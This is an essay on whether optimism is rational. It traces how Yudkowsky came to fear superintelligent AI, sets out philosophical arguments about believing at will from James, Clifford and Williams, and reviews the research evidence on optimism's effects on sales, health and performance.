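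Yudkowsky was relying on the idea that moral questions have true answers, and that any sufficiently intelligent mind would find them and act on them. If that is right, it doesn't matter much who builds the first superintelligence or what goals they give it. In March he wrote that he and another subscriber would do nothing irrevocable until they had enough superintelligence to have "arrived at the same truth", whatever ideas they started with. Yudkowsky was not certain that the idea was right. He asked den Otter whether he was sure enough of three things to deliberately avoid a Singularity brought about by AI: that morality was subjective, that den Otter's own morality was correct, and that AIs would kill him while enhanced humans would be his friends.

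Den Otter thought Yudkowsky had ranked the dangers in the wrong order. He described nanotechnology and ordinary war as "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", whereas a superintelligence would have people completely at its mercy and nobody could predict what it would do. He proposed escaping to Mars and delaying the Singularity, almost regardless of the consequences, until he could become superintelligent himself. Yudkowsky replied that there was effectively no chance of some people surviving the Singularity while others died, because "we're all in this together". Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about Mars, but he later adopted a version of den Otter's fear of superintelligence.

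That August, Yudkowsky was already criticising other people for wishful thinking. He told the list that a fairly large share of its members were "naive technophiles" who thought in "Santa syllogisms": they wanted a Mercedes, nanotechnology was powerful, and so nanotechnology would give them a Mercedes. If he raised the military uses, he said, they repeated the words "active shields". His two complaints in January had been about where optimists directed their attention, while this one was about how they reached their conclusions. His own belief that superintelligence would be benevolent had a similar weakness, since he wanted a rescuer and had concluded that a powerful enough mind would be one.

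### How he came to fear AI

According to his own later account, Yudkowsky changed his mind in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and saw what they would have done if they had worked. By December 2004 he believed that survival depended on someone building a Friendly AI, one deliberately designed to be good for humanity, before someone else built an AI that merely improved itself, which was also difficult but easier. He told the SL4 list that month that he had been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences.

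Yudkowsky blamed the mistake partly on earlier arguments with his parents and other people, who kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He thought they were wrong about human beings, and defending the opposite view prepared him to make the mistake about machines. He did not blame the Extropians, since he thought he would have made the mistake even if nobody on their list had pressed him.

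Yudkowsky gave a fuller explanation four years later in *Raised in Technophilia* (2008). At the age of nine, he read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a reply to writers who had said in the 1960s and 1970s that the Earth was running out of resources. His father used to say that if the present system had existed a hundred years earlier, it would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. Yudkowsky grew up seeing history as a long battle of rationality and hope against ignorance and despair, in which scientists and engineers raised living standards while other people opposed smallpox vaccination, steam engines and anaesthetics in childbirth.

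Treating hope as a sign of rationality did more harm than making Yudkowsky hopeful, because it made gloomy arguments look irrational before anyone had examined them. He was especially suspicious of people who said that technology had risks as well as benefits, because he thought they were looking for easy applause or secretly wanted to regulate technology out of existence. When he found a real risk himself, admitting it felt like joining them.

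Yudkowsky noticed his first mistake in about 1997 or 1998, during a debate about whether people could defend themselves against nanotechnology. Other technophiles were talking about unassailable walls of diamond-like material. Yudkowsky pointed out that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon and that people couldn't even secure computer networks. By the end of the debate, he realised for the first time that intelligent life might not survive. He concluded that he had been too attached to the benefits he expected and had flinched from the thought of extinction.

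That alarming discovery should have made him check his other beliefs about technology, but he left most of them alone. He had been planning to develop AI as fast as possible because it would be wonderful, and he kept the same plan on the new grounds that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology. The plan survived the loss of its original reason, which suggests he may have wanted it to be right all along.

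In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky compared himself to a teenager who knows in principle that car accidents kill people but doesn't wear a seat belt. He always wore a seat belt himself, because he understood that he could die, but he couldn't imagine losing the future. After he accepted that nanotechnology could destroy humanity, he still believed that if humanity survived, the Singularity would be too intelligent to go wrong. Even when he began to think about Friendly AI, he did not feel that he might fail at it. In 2002 he understood that "Nature was allowed to kill me", no matter how good his arguments were or how much better his project was than the others.

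Yudkowsky wrote these accounts years later for readers who wanted lessons in reasoning, so he may have tidied the story. His messages from 1999 support the main outline, though they can't confirm what he felt. They also count against his first objection to dynamic optimism. He spent that year worrying about extinction, which by his own theory should have made him think better, but he focused on the wrong problem and used the worry to argue for building superintelligence quickly.

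### The minefield again

In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky returned to the image of buried explosives, writing that there are many clever arguments for stepping on ground that may contain a landmine, but they sound much less clever after it explodes. He decided that, when he knew so little, only a rule against proceeding until he knew the ground was safe could have saved him. In 1999 he had wanted to cross the minefield quickly because he thought standing still was fatal.

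Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, doubted in the comments that the new rule would work. He expected that making an AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful one, so a group that insisted on solving friendliness first would probably lose the race and have no influence on the result. He added that the group might miss important things by working without a concrete design. Yudkowsky replied that other researchers were ignoring problems that looked to him like "automatic killers", and that nobody could see what the task required while watching rivals and the clock. He was right that winning is worthless if the winner's AI kills everyone, but this doesn't answer Legg's point that a slower group's caution may not protect anyone if another group finishes first.

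Another reader objected that the rule could justify delaying almost any powerful technology, since nobody can prove that such a technology is completely safe. Yudkowsky did not want to go that far. In *Raised in Technophilia* he still thought technophiles had been right about most of history, and he cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000. One commenter thought the estimate left out quack medicines that never reach the market because regulators exist. Another pointed out that an unsafe steam engine in 1800 could kill dozens of people at most, so the good record of past technologies is weak evidence about ones that could kill everybody. Yudkowsky's argument depends on this last point, because without it he has no reason to treat AI differently from steam engines.

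A reader signing as Cormac asked how much these failures had lowered Yudkowsky's confidence in his current thinking, and remarked that he still wrote like someone who had never admitted one. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* later gave two reasons to take those estimates seriously: Yudkowsky may have thought about the subject more than anyone else, and he developed many of the original arguments. But it also identified a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. Cormac's question about calibration is fair, because someone who has moved from certainty that AI will be good to near-certainty that it will be lethal may still be too certain, even if he has corrected the direction of his error.

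More and Yudkowsky were still arguing in January 2026, when they met online with Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer is pro-AI, Yudkowsky argued that superintelligence would kill everyone, while More stressed the danger of not using AI, because ageing is already killing everyone alive. Yudkowsky himself had argued in 1999 that people would die without AI.

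### Bostrom's transhumanism without optimism

Nick Bostrom, who had also been on the Extropians' list, separated transhumanism from optimism without any such change of mind. In a paper first written in 2001, Bostrom (2002) argued that accelerating progress might be bringing humanity to a critical phase, and that nanotechnology and machine intelligence presented "unprecedented opportunities and risks". In 2005 he wrote that transhumanism "does not entail technological optimism". He warned that people could misuse future technologies to cause enormous harm, up to the extinction of intelligent life, and also mentioned slower harms, such as wider inequality and the erosion of meaningful relationships.

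Yudkowsky's reasoning depends on the difference between a value and a forecast. A transhumanist thinks it would be good for people to live much longer and become more intelligent, and that they should develop the technology to do it. A transhumanist can hold these values without predicting that people will succeed rather than destroy themselves in the attempt, just as someone can want to climb a mountain while believing that most climbers die on it. Max More had linked the value and the forecast more closely by making optimism one of the movement's principles.

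Bostrom noted that 150,000 people were dying every day without access to the technologies he hoped for. He considered this a reason, other things being equal, to develop them as quickly as possible, and he did not conclude that people should slow down in general. But he defined existential risks as those that could end intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, and he thought humanity must avoid them "at any cost". Safety from such risks was therefore the one requirement of the transhumanist project that he called non-negotiable. On this view, a transhumanist who learns that a technology is more dangerous than she thought can become less optimistic about it and ask for more precautions while keeping all her values. Yudkowsky had found this adjustment very hard because he had grown up believing that hope put a person on the rational side.

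## Can a person choose optimism without choosing what to believe?

A person can choose to hope for a good outcome, work for it and spend time thinking about it without judging how likely it is. But what she thinks about gradually changes how likely the outcome seems, so this attitude can lead her to a belief she didn't choose. Max More wanted his readers to adopt the attitude and still base the strength of their beliefs on the evidence. Philosophers have argued since the 1870s about whether people can control their beliefs and whether they should try, and several of their examples are closely relevant to his advice.

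### Believing at will

Nobody can believe something just by deciding to. The American psychologist and philosopher William James conceded this in *The Will to Believe*, despite its title. He wrote that people can say that Abraham Lincoln is a myth, that they are well when they are in bed "roaring with rheumatism", or that the two one-dollar bills in their pocket add up to a hundred dollars, but no effort of will can make them believe these things.

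In *Problems of the Self* (1973), the British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that human psychology was not the only obstacle to believing at will. Perhaps nobody can blush at will, but there would be no contradiction in a person who could do it as easily as holding her breath. Williams thought that believing at will would be close to a contradiction, because beliefs aim at truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* credits him with that phrase, which covers several points, including that to believe something is to believe that it is true.

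Suppose a woman could acquire beliefs at will. She would know that she could acquire a belief whether or not it was true, so she could hardly regard it as representing the world. She could keep the belief only if she didn't realise that she had chosen it. Since she could never recognise a case in which she had used this ability, Williams doubted that she could know she had it. He also pointed out that people normally believe what they see because it is there and their eyes are working. A state that they could produce at will would have no such connection to their surroundings.

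Many philosophers think this falls short of a proof, but that hardly matters for optimism, because people have other ways to change their beliefs, such as the hypnotists and drugs Williams mentions. He describes a man whose son has almost certainly drowned at sea. If the father wants his son to be alive, a hypnotist can't help him. If he only wants to stop being miserable, seeing a hypnotist makes some sense, though Williams calls the project deeply irrational. The father would also have to lose every other belief that might lead him back to the truth, and Williams thinks there might be no end to these. To deceive himself without a hypnotist, he would have to avoid the evidence, so he would need to know where it was.

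People who want AI to turn out well are like the father who wants his son to be alive. Believing that it will turn out well doesn't give them what they want, unless the belief changes what they or other people do.

### The shipowner and the careless driver

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician William Clifford described a shipowner who talks himself into a convenient belief. The man is about to send out a ship full of emigrants. He knows that it is old, was not very well built and has often needed repairs, and people have suggested to him that it may not be seaworthy. An overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that the ship has come home safely from many voyages, puts his trust in Providence and dismisses his suspicions about the builders as ungenerous. He comes to believe sincerely that the ship is safe, but it sinks in mid-ocean and he collects the insurance.

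Clifford held the owner guilty of the passengers' deaths, because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". He would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, since his guilt depended on how he came by the belief. The owner came to believe by choosing which thoughts to dwell on, without ever willing himself to believe anything.

Some of those thoughts were reasonable. The earlier voyages were evidence that the ship was sound, just as the good record of past technologies is some evidence about new ones. But each voyage had also made the ship older, and the owner didn't go on to consider that.

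Clifford concluded that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". He meant this to cover careless suspicion as well as careless optimism like the shipowner's. In another of his stories, some islanders accuse a religious minority of stealing children to convert them. A commission finds that the accused are innocent and that the accusers could easily have learned this if they had inquired fairly.

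Clifford's rule is too blunt as he states it, because evidence comes in degrees. Suppose the owner's evidence supported a 90% chance of a safe crossing. He would be entitled to think that the ship would probably arrive, but he would also have to accept a 10% chance of drowning everyone on board, and he ought to pay for the overhaul. On this version, his fault was a failure of calibration, because he let himself feel certain of a safe crossing when his evidence made it only probable.

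Clifford considered the reply that the owner could have stayed optimistic and had the ship inspected anyway. He agreed that the owner should order the inspection however sure he felt, but doubted that he would do it properly. Clifford argued that nobody who holds a strong belief on one side of a question, or even wishes to hold one, can investigate it as fairly as someone in real doubt. If he is right, More's advice to be hopeful and also examine the evidence critically is harder to follow than it sounds. Clifford probably overstated the point, since scientists often test ideas they hope to confirm. James thought that the best investigator was someone eager for one answer and equally nervous about fooling himself.

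In *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)* (2007), Yudkowsky considered whether a person could sensibly choose her own biases. The title comes from George Orwell's *1984*, in which officials train themselves to forget a fact and then to forget that they forgot it. Someone might propose a "second-order rationality", in which she decides when to be rational and lets herself be over-optimistic wherever this would make her happier. Yudkowsky answered that she would be choosing blindly unless she first formed an accurate picture of the world and used it to work out the harm the optimism would do her. She would then have to forget that picture.

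His example is a driver who overrates her skill, so she doesn't worry or wear a seat belt. She may be fine for years, or she may end up paralysed. To decide whether the peace of mind is worth the danger, she has to know how well she really drives, and once she knows that, she no longer overrates herself.

Yudkowsky was denying only that people can work out beforehand what they would lose by deceiving themselves, and then do it because it seems worthwhile. They can still deceive themselves as the shipowner did. Someone else can know what they would lose, which partly solves the problem. A driving instructor may see that a nervous pupil is safe enough and would drive better if she relaxed, so he can encourage her. The pupil then relies on the instructor to know when encouragement would be dangerous, but an optimist who encourages herself has no one to do this for her.

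### How attention changes belief

Williams suspected that trying to forget an unpleasant truth is different from trying to believe a falsehood, because ideally all of a person's beliefs would be true, but there is no similar ideal of believing every truth. This is a good defence of More's selective focus. Someone who enjoys a film and ignores her sore back for two hours has not come to believe anything false.

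The defence works for one truth at a time, but it fails when a person repeatedly leaves out truths of the same kind. Suppose there are ten independent reports on whether a technology will turn out well, five good and five bad. Each good report doubles the odds of a good outcome, and each bad one halves them. A reader who starts at even odds and takes in all ten ends where she began. If she takes in all the good reports but only two of the bad ones, she doubles the odds five times and halves them twice, and ends at 8 to 1.

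| How she reads the ten reports | Odds of a good outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in all ten | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Takes in five good, two bad | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Takes in two good, five bad | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| Takes in all ten, but treats each bad one as worth only 1.5 to 1 | 4.2 to 1 | 81% |

The reader who reaches 89% has believed no false reports and made no arithmetic errors, and she may sincerely say that she follows the evidence. But if the full evidence supports 50%, her expected Brier score is 0.40, worse than the 0.25 she would expect from a forecast of 50%. She will also spend too little on precautions, because she thinks the chance of a bad outcome is about one in nine when it is one in two.

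The last row of the table describes someone who reads everything but looks harder for flaws in the reports she dislikes. In an experiment by the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, people who disagreed about whether the death penalty deters murder read the same mixed evidence and ended further apart than they started. So a person can read both sides diligently and still drift towards the one she favours.

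Pessimists have the same problem in reverse. Someone who looks for failures all day, perhaps because it is her job, may take in five bad reports and two good ones and conclude that disaster is very likely. Her work may be more useful than the optimist's, but her estimate is wrong by just as much.

A reader can correct for her own selection if she knows how many reports she put aside and why. Suppose she reached odds of 8 to 1 after putting aside three reports whose titles showed they were bad news. She can count each one as halving the odds without reading it, which brings her back to even odds. But More also advised optimists to choose encouraging company, and a person who has arranged her friends and her reading so that bad reports seldom reach her can't count the ones she missed.

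It is safer to make the estimate first. She can read all ten reports, write down 50%, and then spend the rest of the week on the most promising of the good ones. She can then be as selective in her attention as More recommends without changing the recorded estimate. She needs to write it down because if she reconstructs it from memory a month later, she will mostly remember the reports she worked on. When new reports arrive, she also needs to repeat the process and include all of them.

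### When belief changes the facts

James was interested in cases where, unlike in all these examples, the outcome depends on what a person believes. In an address at Harvard in 1880, he imagined climbing in the Alps and getting into a place he could escape only by a terrible leap. He has never made such a leap, so he has no evidence that he can. If he is hopeful and sure of himself, he will make a leap he might otherwise have missed. If he has just read Clifford and thinks it would be a sin to act on an untested assumption, he will hesitate until he is exhausted, then jump in despair and fall. James says that he will turn out to be right whether he believes he can make the leap or believes he can't, but believing he can is greatly to his advantage.

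James wrote that the movements of the stars and the facts of history are what they are whatever he would prefer, and that preference can only cloud his judgment of them. His argument was about facts that a person helps to make. He wrote *M* for the whole world apart from the thinker's reaction to it, and *x* for that reaction and its results. Someone who studies only *M* can't know how things will end, because the ending depends on *M* + *x*.

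James was unfair to Clifford, who said that people often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence doesn't yet justify belief, partly because acting produces new evidence. A climber who follows Clifford can therefore jump without believing that he will make it. James's argument works only if a climber who merely acts as if he will succeed jumps worse than one who is convinced of it. That may be true of a leap, where fear makes the legs shake, but it's much less obvious for work that takes years.

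Suppose James is right about the leap, and the climber succeeds 90% of the time when he is confident and 20% of the time when he is not. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Whether he expects a 90% or a 20% chance of success, holding that expectation makes it accurate. Both expectations are therefore calibrated, and he can't choose between them on the evidence alone.

He can't use the Brier score to choose between confidence and doubt either. The confident climber has the better expected score, 0.09 against 0.16 for the doubtful one. But if doubters succeeded only 5% of the time, the doubtful climber would have the better score, 0.0475, and a climber who wanted only to forecast well would choose to doubt himself and almost certainly fall. He should choose confidence because he wants to live, and wanting to live is not a reason to think that anything is true.

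Williams's argument is weak here because he had in mind a person who acquires a belief whether or not it is true, whereas the climber can know that his confidence would be justified if he acquired it. *Believing at Will Is Possible*, a 2015 reply to Williams, discusses self-fulfilling beliefs of this kind. Yudkowsky's objection is also weaker, because the climber can become confident without forgetting any of the figures and still be right. His difficulty is practical. While he is doubtful, his chance is 20%, and knowing that confidence would help may not make him confident, so a companion's encouragement may help him more than philosophical argument.

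James also arranged the example so that the climber has no other way down. If there were a slow path that was safe 99% of the time, a climber who had worked up his confidence might still leap and take an unnecessary one-in-ten risk of death. He should be doubtful while he chooses the route and confident once he starts to jump. He may be able to do both for a single leap, because he chooses before he jumps. People who run a long project have to keep reconsidering their plan while they carry it out, so they need doubt and confidence at the same time.

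It also matters whose life is at risk. James claimed the right to believe without proof when the stake was his own and mattered enough for him to choose which risk to run. His climber risked only his own life, while Clifford's shipowner stayed on land and risked the lives of others. It is therefore consistent to agree with James about the climber and with Clifford about the shipowner. A company that builds powerful AI is at least as much like the shipowner as the climber, because most of the people who would suffer from its mistakes had no part in the decision.

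In James's other well-known example, a few robbers can loot a whole train, although the passengers outnumber them, because the robbers trust one another and each passenger fears that he will be shot before anyone joins him. If every passenger believed that the whole carriage would rise with him, they would all rise, and nobody would try to rob trains. James counts this as another case in which faith helps to create the fact. But a single passenger who talks himself into that faith will be shot. Unlike the climber's confidence, the passenger's helps him only if the others share it and act on it, so he needs evidence that they will, such as a promise or a signal.

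Confidence can also make the outcome worse. Suppose that people who feel safe take fewer precautions, so that if someone gives a good outcome the probability p, its true chance is 0.9 − 0.6p. (These numbers are invented as well.) Her belief is calibrated only if it equals the true chance:

p = 0.9 − 0.6p, so 1.6p = 0.9 and p = 0.5625

| What she believes | True chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|
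| 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| 0.2 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 0.9 |

If she believes her chance of success is 0.9, it is actually 0.36. Unlike the climber, who could hold either of two calibrated beliefs, she has only one available, and the more optimistic she is, the lower her chance of success. If she repeated the venture many times and each time adopted the success rate she had last observed, her belief would go from 0.9 to 0.36, then to 0.684, then to about 0.49, and gradually settle at the calibrated value, 0.5625. She could not adjust this way in a venture that could kill everyone, because she would not get a second try. The shipowner was in this kind of situation, because he cancelled the overhaul out of confidence in his ship.

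The bottom row is awkward for people who recommend calibration. She has the best chance of a good outcome, 0.9, when she believes that one is impossible. If she cared only about the result, this terrifying and badly mistaken belief would serve her better than an accurate one. But confidence doesn't have to make her careless. If she commits to a full inspection every time, however safe she feels, the true chance stays at 0.9 and she can believe 0.9 without harm. Similarly, a climber who has practised until his legs are steady even when he is afraid no longer needs to be sure of himself. Where people can build the effort or the care into a routine, they can believe whatever the evidence supports.

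In *Hope*, the philosopher Luc Bovens (2021) observes that hoping to jump a creek makes a person more likely to clear it, but hoping for sun at Sunday's picnic doesn't affect the weather. He thinks people notice the first effect and then wrongly assume that hope improves their chances in general.

### Hope without expectation

Bovens describes one way to be positive about the future without predicting that it will be good. On his account, to hope for something is to want it, believe that it might or might not happen, and spend some time imagining it. Hope requires no minimum probability, so a person can hope to win the lottery while knowing she almost certainly won't. He distinguishes hoping from being hopeful, which includes seeing things in a positive light and assuming all will be well. Someone at the bedside of a very sick relative may say she is still hoping but is no longer hopeful.

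Bovens finds in hope much of what More wanted from optimism. Imagining the goal gives people a rest from their troubles, strengthens their resolve and leads them to look for ways to reach it. It also helps them take good risks. Bovens retells a story by the economist Paul Samuelson, who offered a colleague a bet in which the colleague would win $200 if a coin came up heads and pay $100 if it came up tails. The colleague refused a single toss but said he would accept a hundred. One toss is a good bet for anyone who can afford to lose, since it is worth $50 on average, and Bovens thinks that hope counteracts the fear that makes people turn it down. The colleague doesn't need to believe that heads is more likely than tails. Bovens adds that the bet is a bad one for someone who can't afford to lose $100. Hope should then give way to fear, which usefully draws attention to the loss.

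By definition, then, hope does not change a person's forecast. Bovens doubts that this reliably holds in practice. He compares a hoping person who tries to stick to the evidence with someone who tries not to eat the peanuts within reach. One reason is that vivid images can be hard to tell from reality, just as people can't always tell whether they remember a childhood event or only heard about it. The same danger applies to the ten reports, since a person who keeps imagining success will recall the good ones more easily. *Are Hopeful Imaginings Valuable?* challenges his claim that hope requires such images. If that challenge succeeds, people could hope without them and distort their estimates less, but they would lose many of the benefits, which Bovens attributes mostly to the imagining.

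Adrienne Martin (2013), in *How We Hope*, separates the forecast from the attitude more sharply. She holds that to hope for an outcome is to treat certain feelings, plans and imaginings about it as justified. According to a review of the book, she applies no standard of rationality to a person's desire, but requires the probability the person assigns to follow the evidence. She treats whether to build feelings and plans around that probability as a practical question that depends on what doing so would be good for.

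Suppose two patients are offered a treatment that works 1% of the time. One thinks about recovery every day and plans a trip for next summer, while the other puts her affairs in order and declines to think about recovery. On Martin's view, both can be rational, and neither has made a mistake about medicine. Martin's account also suggests testing whether hope has affected belief by asking both patients for the odds. If the hopeful patient now says 10%, her attitude has changed her estimate. She is at some risk of this, because Martin allows her the same imaginings that worried Bovens.

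Blöser and Stahl (2017), in *Fundamental Hope and Practical Identity*, object that an important kind of hope doesn't have to be justified by what it achieves. This kind may put less pressure on belief, because a patient who hopes in order to fight her illness has a motive to think the fight is going well, while one who hopes for no further purpose does not. But every kind of hope depends at least partly on the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes hope as responsive to facts about what is possible and likely, and on Bovens's account a person who becomes certain that recovery is impossible has to stop hoping for it.

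Jason Crawford's prescriptive optimism, the decision to work for a good outcome whatever one expects, is the least vulnerable to the attention problem because it doesn't require anyone to imagine success or dwell on good news. A prescriptive optimist can spend every working day on the five bad reports, because finding out what might go wrong is often the most useful thing she can do. But after some years she will want her work to have been worthwhile, and Clifford would say that this wish makes her a worse judge of whether it was. Her decision to work for a good future also doesn't tell her which project to work on, so she still needs estimates and has to get them in the ordinary way.

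John Danaher's definition of optimism includes a belief, so he can't avoid the problem by saying that optimism is only a decision. He concluded in 2022 that strong forms of techno-optimism are indefensible but that a modest form, based on what people are able to do, may be defensible. The modest optimist believes that good can prevail over bad if people work at it. Selective attention is unlikely to make this belief false, because it is such a weak claim. But the modest optimist has to watch for the slide from "we could succeed" to "we probably will", which feels like a small step when she is surrounded by encouraging reports.

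Danaher argues for staying optimistic because optimism encourages people to work for the future they want. This applies James's argument about the climber to a whole society. The argument is sound if optimists work harder and stay as careful as before. If they relax, as the shipowner did, optimism makes that future less likely, and the same reasoning supports worry instead.

An honest person who gets bad news can still hope, stick to a decision to work and believe that success is possible, but can't keep More's positive expectations, except in cases like the leap, where confidence itself makes success likely.

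## Does an optimistic attitude improve results?

Optimism makes people persist longer at difficult tasks, but the evidence that it makes them succeed is much weaker, and optimism often makes their predictions less accurate. In a 1997 essay that Fabulich reposted for other Extropians, Max More claimed to offer "sound scientific evidence" that optimism promotes success and health. If More was right, ordinary work often resembles the mountain leap that William James described, in which believing you can make the jump helps you make it.

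### Seligman's insurance agents

Much of More's evidence came from the psychologist Martin Seligman, who studied "explanatory style", a person's usual way of explaining why things happen to her. After a failure, a pessimist in Seligman's sense blames herself, expects the cause to last and thinks it will spoil everything else she does. An optimist thinks the cause is temporary and affects only this case. Seligman measured this with a questionnaire in which people make no forecasts, and which covers only a small part of what More meant by dynamic optimism.

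Seligman wanted to test people in a job full of rejection, and he chose life insurance sales. About half of the agents hired by Metropolitan Life quit within a year, and he told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that those who quit "tend to be pessimists". In Annenberg Learner's *Interview Excerpt*, he says that his team tested 15,000 applicants. According to More, the company hired a thousand of them, half optimists and half pessimists. It also hired a "special force" of 129 people who had failed its usual selection test but scored high for optimism.

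The table shows More's figures, with the sales of the regular pessimists set at 100 in each year.

| Group | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Regular pessimists | 100 | 100 |
| Regular optimists | 108 | 131 |
| Special force | 121 | 157 |

More adds that the special force outsold the average of the regular force by 27% over the two years. His other figures imply the same result if the pessimists sold about the same amount in both years. He understates the difference when he says that the special force did at least as well as the regular optimists, since on these figures it outsold them by 12% in the first year and 20% in the second.

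This is More's best evidence. Seligman measured optimism before the agents started work, so their sales could not have caused it. The special force's results also make it unlikely that the questionnaire merely measured the same thing as the company's own test. Philip Corr and Jeffrey Gray later found a link between explanatory style and sales among male insurance agents in Britain, so the correlation has been replicated at least once outside Seligman's group.

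But nobody in the study made pessimists more optimistic and then measured their sales. Optimistic applicants may have had more success in earlier jobs, or more friends who could afford insurance. Those advantages would give them good reason to be optimistic, and would probably help them sell more insurance whatever their outlook. The result is therefore a much stronger reason for a company to hire optimists than for a pessimistic agent to change his outlook. Peter Schulman, who managed research in Seligman's laboratory, wrote that training programmes could turn pessimism into optimism. He was also president of a human resources consulting firm, so he had a commercial interest in the idea.

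Quitting makes the sales figures harder to interpret. If the totals include agents who left, the optimists could have sold more simply by staying. If the totals exclude them, the remaining pessimists were probably the tougher ones, and the figures understate the difference between optimists and pessimists. More doesn't say which method Seligman used.

### Students, teams, elections and cancer

More also cites results for 300 first-year students at the University of Pennsylvania, where optimists tended to get better grades than pessimists of equal academic ability. Among 1,200 new cadets at the West Point military academy, the ones who dropped out over two years were the pessimists. The West Point result, like part of the insurance result, measures retention.

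More cites a study in which Seligman's team analysed what the Boston Celtics and New Jersey Nets said about their defeats in the 1983–84 basketball season and predicted how each team would do in the next one. The Celtics explained their defeats away, while the Nets said things like "We are all missing everything". But the Celtics won the championship in 1983–84, so they had good grounds for treating a defeat as an accident. More says that in baseball's National League, optimism predicted success even after the researchers allowed for team quality. That answers the objection only to the extent that they could measure quality.

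More reports that in nine of the ten American presidential elections from 1948 to 1984, the candidate who gave the more pessimistic nomination acceptance speech lost. This is striking, since coin tosses would predict at least nine of ten elections correctly about 1% of the time, but ten elections are too few to separate the effect of optimism from other influences. More illustrates the result with Dwight Eisenhower's promise to go to Korea, but Eisenhower made it in October 1952, three months after his acceptance speech, so it can't have been part of the evidence.

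More's most important claim is about cancer, and it is the one later research has supported least. The British study he cites followed 69 women with breast cancer and found that those who fought the disease optimistically were more likely to survive for five years. In 1999 Maggie Watson and colleagues, including Steven Greer, who had worked on the original study, found no benefit from a "fighting spirit" among 578 women, although those who felt very helpless did somewhat worse. In 2002 Mark Petticrew and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of coping and cancer survival and found little consistent evidence that how patients coped made an important difference. A patient who believes More's claim may also blame herself if the cancer comes back.

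The evidence on general health is better. In a Dutch study described in Scientific American, death rates over nine years were 63% lower among optimistic men than among pessimistic men, and 35% lower among optimistic women than among pessimistic women. The researchers adjusted for smoking, diet and several other factors. In 2019 Alan Rozanski and colleagues combined studies covering about 229,000 people and found a much smaller difference in deaths. Optimists had 14% fewer deaths and 35% fewer heart attacks and similar events. Healthy people have more to be optimistic about, and researchers can't be sure that statistical adjustment removes this effect. Seligman once randomly assigned pessimistic students to optimism workshops, and they later made fewer visits to the college health service. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence that optimism improves health, though students may visit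 the doctor less without being healthier.

### Making people optimistic

Researchers can isolate the effect of optimism by making some people more optimistic than others and comparing their results. In *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015) did this by giving people false predictions. In one experiment, 102 people took a short practice test in guessing strangers' ages from photographs. The researchers then told a randomly chosen half that they would probably get 70% right on the real test, and the other half 30%. They repeated the experiment with mathematics questions, first with 203 people online and then with Berkeley students in person.

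| Test | Prediction people heard | Average score they expected | Average score they got | Overestimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages | 70% | 65.8% | 42.7% | 23.1 |
| Guessing ages | 30% | 43.9% | 39.4% | 4.5 |
| Mathematics, online | 70% | 68.4% | 45.3% | 23.1 |
| Mathematics, online | 30% | 46.5% | 44.0% | 2.5 |
| Mathematics, in person | 70% | 70.4% | 54.4% | 16.0 |
| Mathematics, in person | 30% | 56.9% | 54.0% | 2.9 |

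The encouraging prediction raised people's expectations by 13 to 22 points but their scores by at most 3.3 points, a difference that could easily be chance. It also made their forecasts much less accurate. Seligman had similarly noted that optimists overestimate their ability even when researchers pay them to be accurate.

In a further mathematics experiment, Tenney and colleagues included people who heard no prediction, and these people overestimated their scores by about 12 points. The discouraged groups forecast better because the false warning happened to cancel most of this existing error, not because pessimism is accurate. The discouraged group also got the best scores in that experiment, but the researchers traced this to its members having been slightly better at mathematics from the start.

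Other participants, who could win prizes for accurate guesses, read about the experiments and predicted the results. They expected the encouraged group to score 14 points higher in guessing ages and 12 points higher in the online mathematics test. Tenney and colleagues suggest that people see confident athletes win and optimistic patients recover, but overlook the possibility that these people are confident because their chances are better.

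Optimism did affect persistence. The researchers gave 310 people twelve *Where's Waldo?* puzzles, in which they looked for a small figure in a crowded picture and could give up at any time. Those told they were good at this searched for an average of 15 minutes, compared with 12.4 minutes for those told they were bad at it (about 20% longer). They also found Waldo 5.6 times, compared with 5.3 (about 5% more often), but only the difference in time was statistically significant.

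These experiments are limited because a false prediction about a quiz is a poor substitute for an attitude cultivated for years. The quizzes also depended largely on ability, whereas an insurance agent who makes more calls will normally sell more policies. Tenney and colleagues accept that optimism might matter more in a task that depends only on effort, and say it would be "reckless" to assume that it never helps. Tenney told the David Eccles School of Business that people will expect and value optimism from leaders and from entrepreneurs seeking money. An entrepreneur may therefore gain from sounding optimistic even if her optimism doesn't improve the product, and her investors then bear part of the cost.

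Most people seem to know that optimism is not always useful. In another of the experiments, 80 people read about characters such as Jane, who has invested in a business with a 65% chance of success, and said how likely she should think success was. They wanted her to be accurate if she had decisions to make and optimistic if she needed motivation to work.

### Expecting success and imagining it

Max More advised optimists to dwell on encouraging thoughts, but imagining a good result can have the opposite effect from expecting one. Oettingen and Mayer (2002), in *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, asked 83 male students in Munich how likely they were to find a suitable job, and how often they had pleasant or unpleasant daydreams about starting work. Two years later, the researchers reached 40 of them. Those who had thought success more likely had received more job offers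 and earned more. Those who had pleasant daydreams more often had received fewer offers, earned less and sent out fewer applications. Oettingen and Mayer found the same contrast among students with a crush, students facing an exam and patients recovering from hip surgery.

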